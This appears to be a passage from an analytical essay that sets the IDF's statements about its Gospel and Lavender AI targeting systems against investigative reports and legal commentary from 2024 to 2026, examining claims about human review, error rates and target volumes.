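Sylvia drew on +972 Magazine for much of what had changed his mind, so the second commentary does not independently confirm Abraham's work. The argument from numbers is his own, but it depends on which count of new targets is right. If the directorate marked 1,200 in 27 days, or about 44 a day, its staff of hundreds could have prepared every one by hand. If it marked 12,000, or about 444 a day, his suspicion is much more plausible. The argument is stronger when applied to checking. The Jerusalem Post reported that staff confirm shortly before an attack that a banked target is still in place and that no civilians have moved into the line of fire. Old targets need that check as much as new ones, and the army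 was striking about 444 targets a day.

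## The denials of 2024 and the IDF's later statements

Abraham published his second investigation on 3 April 2024, and the IDF responded the same day. Its printed reply to his first report had not mentioned the Gospel. This time it disputed his account of the software, and at least one of its denials is hard to reconcile with what its officers had said in public.

### What Abraham reported about Lavender

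Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham how the army used Lavender, the AI system at the centre of his report. It rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people, most of them as junior operatives. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man. The army could then bomb the target, subject to an estimate of civilian deaths. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks would take about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours if each took half an hour.

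The sources also said the army knew that about 10 percent of the people marked did not belong to Hamas's military wing. The figure came from a manual check of several hundred names. Based on that check, the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but the error rate may not apply to the whole 37,000. B. said the total kept changing with the threshold, and that on days without enough targets officers attacked people with lower ratings. Mistakes were probably more common among those people than in the sample.

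In an interview for The New Yorker's *Inside Israel's Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), Abraham said that the rule of checking only the target's sex applied in certain parts of the military, and that some junior officers found it so outrageous that they checked more than it required.

### The IDF's answers

In its reply to +972 Magazine, the IDF denied using AI to incriminate targets, meaning to establish that someone is a legitimate target. It called the software "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination" and said an analyst must examine every target independently. By this account, software helps incriminate people, and the dispute is over how much.

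The IDF went further in its answer to The Guardian, which had also reported Abraham's findings. The IDF denied using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts who is one. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the denial from the IDF's website on 3 April.

The IDF also said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not "a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Abraham's sources had described a list of suspects whom officers treated as confirmed, so the word "confirmed" could make the IDF's statement accurate even if everything they told him was true. Four days later an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, left out that word and said that Lavender was not a list of operatives eligible for attack. UPI (2024) found his distinction unclear, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target. He presumably meant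 that Lavender listed suspects rather than proven militants, but that distinction protects people only if someone checks whether each suspect is a militant.

The IDF said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. Shoshani added that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target. But these are rules, while B. was describing what he did. The IDF did not say how long a check took, and it did not mention the 37,000 names or the 10 percent error rate.

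The IDF's response, as printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), opens with a sentence that the IDF's own page lacks. That sentence calls some of the claims "baseless in fact" and attributes others to a flawed understanding of IDF directives and international law. The IDF did not specify which claims were which, so readers cannot tell whether it considered the 20-second check an invention or a misunderstanding.

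The IDF was clearer about civilian deaths, rejecting any suggestion that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said it weighs the expected harm of each strike individually. Abraham's sources had said that in the first weeks of the war, the army applied a fixed limit of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to strikes on junior militants, without weighing each case.

### The denials beside the earlier claims

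The table sets the answers of April 2024 beside the nearest earlier statements.

| Subject | Earlier statement | April 2024 | How they fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of production | The Gospel produces targets "at a fast pace" (IDF, November 2023) | No mention of speed | No contradiction, but the boast is gone |
| Role of AI | A "key component and power multiplier" (senior officer, 2021) | "Merely tools for analysts" (IDF) | A much more modest description |
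| People or buildings | A tool that locates "dangerous people" (Col. Yoav, in Israel Defense) | No AI system identifies operatives or predicts who is one (IDF) | They conflict on any ordinary reading |
| Human review | People check recommendations and take the decisions (2021 to 2023) | Analysts must check independently (IDF) | They agree |

In its introduction to the interview, The New Yorker compared the November 2023 statement about automatic tools with the IDF's response to the Lavender report. Abraham does not discuss this comparison in the interview. Both statements could be true, because the November one was about the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other objects, while the April denial was about systems that identify people.

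Yoav's lecture is a more serious problem for the IDF, because he was talking about people. He described software that ranked them by their resemblance to known militants, and Human Rights Watch (2024) quotes him saying it was "for finding new terrorists". Ranking people by how likely they are to be militants is prediction in any ordinary sense.

In the Lavender report, Abraham presented the lecture and the book by the commander of Unit 8200 as hints that such machines existed. He then contrasted Yoav's assurance that people make the decisions with what his own sources said happened in practice. The Guardian made a more damaging comparison that April in an article that set footage of the lecture against the IDF's denial. The IDF replied that the two did not conflict.

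The IDF could be right. It wrote its denial in the present tense, so it may have stopped using the tool that Yoav described, although he had said the unit was still operating it. Or it may use "identifies" only for the formal decision, which an analyst makes after the software offers a name. That would explain the part of the denial about identification, but not the part about prediction.

Yoav may also have been describing a tool other than Lavender. Human Rights Watch believes his tool was either Lavender or another that uses the same technology, a type of machine learning called positive unlabeled learning. Developers train the algorithm on data about known militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. If his tool was not Lavender, the IDF may have been right to call Lavender a database. Its general denial would still be wrong, because it covered every AI system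 the IDF uses.

Human Rights Watch says this method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is too strong if the army did check several hundred names by hand, but the worry is reasonable. The unlabeled group contains both civilians and undiscovered militants, so developers cannot count the algorithm's mistakes until someone investigates the people it picked out.

However, Human Rights Watch agrees with the IDF on autonomy. It concluded that the tools are not autonomous weapons, that each requires human input and oversight, and that a person separately decides whether to attack.

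### Retreat or consistency

Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, argues that the IDF has been consistent in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He regards both tools as decision support, with The Gospel pointing analysts to objects that may be military and Lavender collecting what is known about a person an analyst is already assessing. An army with as much surveillance as Israel's can easily overlook a relevant report, he argues, so software that finds it should prevent some mistakes. He also suggests that failing to use such tools might sometimes breach the legal duty to take precautions.

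Schmitt thinks that critics take the 20 seconds out of context, because reviewing Lavender's output is only one step of several. This is a fair point, but the later steps help a man wrongly marked as a militant only if somebody checks again whether he is one. Estimating civilian deaths or choosing a bomb does not involve that check. The IDF says that a more senior intelligence officer must approve each identification, and the protection depends on how carefully that officer reviews it. Schmitt says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses either system, and he finds reports of analysts accepting whatever the software generates "especially troubling". He also writes that Lavender has no predictive function, but he does not discuss Yoav's lecture.

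In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott (2024) argues that the IDF and Abraham's sources may both be telling the truth, because the IDF was describing how its tools and procedures are supposed to work, while the sources were describing what happened in the first weeks of the war. He hypothesizes that the military built the software to help analysts and that officers under pressure turned it into "a validation tool". He points out that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second check.

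Elliott supports this with the pace of the bombing. The air force said it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, and finds it implausible that they could have reviewed so many targets diligently. But by his figures, each lawyer would have had nearly 17 minutes per target, which is hurried but much longer than 20 seconds. According to Abraham's sources, the army also approved general use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, so the first 100 hours are weak evidence of how officers handled them.

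A former military lawyer named Cox objected in a comment on the article that lawyers need not review every file, and that scholars should treat anonymous testimony with extreme caution. He is probably right about the lawyers. But the IDF's rules require an analyst to check every target, and Elliott's argument could rest on that requirement alone.

Elliott's distinction between design and use explains the disagreement over human review well. It does not justify the denial about prediction, which concerned what kind of software the IDF has, not how carefully officers use it. On prediction, the IDF seems to have retreated from what Yoav had said openly a year earlier. In 2023 its officers were showing off a technical success. By April 2024 the IDF had good reason to choose its words more carefully, because it was answering an accusation that the same kind of technology had helped to kill thousands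 of civilians.

### The page of June 2024

The IDF (2024) gave its fullest account on 18 June, on a web page titled *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*. It named both systems and confirmed that it had first used the Gospel operationally in 2021. It wrote that the Gospel "fuses" large amounts of data and suggests that analysts focus their research on objects with "greater potential of a military affiliation". It said that an analyst must examine the basis for the suggestion and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the result. It described Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that connects data points about operatives, and said that an analyst cannot rely solely on a person's inclusion in it.

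The IDF said it was "completely false" that these systems use AI to select targets autonomously. Abraham had instead claimed that people approved the targets after checking almost nothing. The rule that software cannot be the "sole basis" for a target also allows very thin checks. For example, an officer who has Lavender's rating and a recording of a male voice is not relying on the rating alone, though the recording adds almost no evidence about whether the man is a militant.

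On the page, the IDF denies that its tools independently identify operatives or predict who is one, and says that Lavender "complements existing processes for identifying terror operatives". It does not repeat its broader April denial that it has any AI that does this, although that answer is still on its website. The page's narrower position is much easier to reconcile with Yoav's lecture.

According to a notice on the page, the IDF last updated it on 19 October 2026. The notice does not list the changes, but the main position is clearly older, because Schmitt summarised nearly all of it ten days after the page first appeared, and the IDF repeated some of its sentences almost word for word in January 2025. The questions and answers at the end may be newer, but they mostly repeat the text above them.

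### Answers to the American newspapers

In December 2024 the Washington Post published its investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Three people familiar with Lavender told the Post that it scored people by how likely they were to belong to a militant group. This supports Abraham's account of the function the IDF had denied, but the sources are again anonymous, and some may also have spoken to him.

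The Post's account of human review falls between the IDF's and B.'s. Analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender. Two people said the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the predictions. If these accounts are right, the military had a safeguard and weakened it, which is close to what Elliott had proposed.

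The IDF told the Post that claims its use of AI endangered lives were "off the mark". It said the tools had, "if anything", minimised collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. The tools may have made each assessment more accurate, but the number of mistakes could still have risen because the army was attacking many more people.

On 26 December, shortly before the Post's investigation appeared, The New York Times had reported that some units treated a person as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. The IDF (2025) replied on 26 January that it was unaware of any such cases, which would have breached its protocols. It objected that the claim came from only three officers out of more than a hundred people interviewed, and said it could not assess the credibility of anonymous sources. The objection about anonymity is stronger than the one about numbers, since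 many of the people interviewed may have known nothing about Lavender.

In the same reply, the IDF conceded that in certain phases of the war officers had lacked the time or resources for some methods of estimating civilian casualties, but said this did not violate the law. This is an official acknowledgement that the pace of the war affected how thoroughly officers could check a strike, though the concession does not cover how they identified militants.

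### Officers' accounts since 2025

While the IDF was playing down the role of AI, people who had built its systems continued to praise the technology. The former senior officer who told The Jerusalem Post in September 2025 that Israel was fighting the world's first AI war said that the military had "400 new targets" on some days and hit half of them the same day, compared with only 50 to 100 targets found in a year in 2009. He also said that AI had driven 80 percent of strikes during the ground war in Lebanon, with algorithms identifying targets and distinguishing civilians from combatants. He said the military had adopted AI "to differentiate between civilians and terrorists".

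Software that does this identifies operatives, even if it also has other functions. The officer spoke anonymously after leaving the army, where he had worked on digital infrastructure, so his interview is not an official admission. But he meant to defend the IDF, and he evidently saw nothing embarrassing in a capability that it had denied having.

Serving officers were more careful during the 2026 campaign against Iran. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, Col. Rotem Bashi, who commands the military software unit Matzpen, described AI tools that help build attack plans and assess the damage afterwards. A system called Loham matches the target bank with available aircraft, munitions and fuel. Bashi told The Jerusalem Post that Matzpen's software had "helped decide priorities" and plan whole waves of attacks. Calcalist reported that a senior military official who briefed Israeli reporters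 also listed mission planning among the uses of AI, along with drone detection and civilian alerts.

These accounts give AI a wider role than the IDF described in June 2024. The IDF's page covers tools for intelligence analysts and presents strike planning as a separate stage, at which officers from several professions reassess the target. By 2026, software was also helping to plan strikes, so a commander could be approving a target that one system had suggested, in a plan that another had helped write.

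Ynetnews reported more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, or over 1,000 a day, which is more than twice the rate in Gaza in the autumn of 2023. It did not make clear whether the figure included American strikes.

Military officials gave the same assurance about human control to Ynetnews' *The first AI war?*, saying that AI would never make decisions for them and that senior officers review each target individually. The article also cited foreign reports that Israel had used the Gospel and Lavender against Iran, but it quoted no Israeli official confirming this.

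Critics have begun to treat human approval as part of the problem. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, published by +972 Magazine on 30 November, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. To answer this, the IDF would have to show how often analysts rejected the software's suggestions, and why. Repeating that a person approves every strike is not enough, because Ben Daniel questions the value of that approval.
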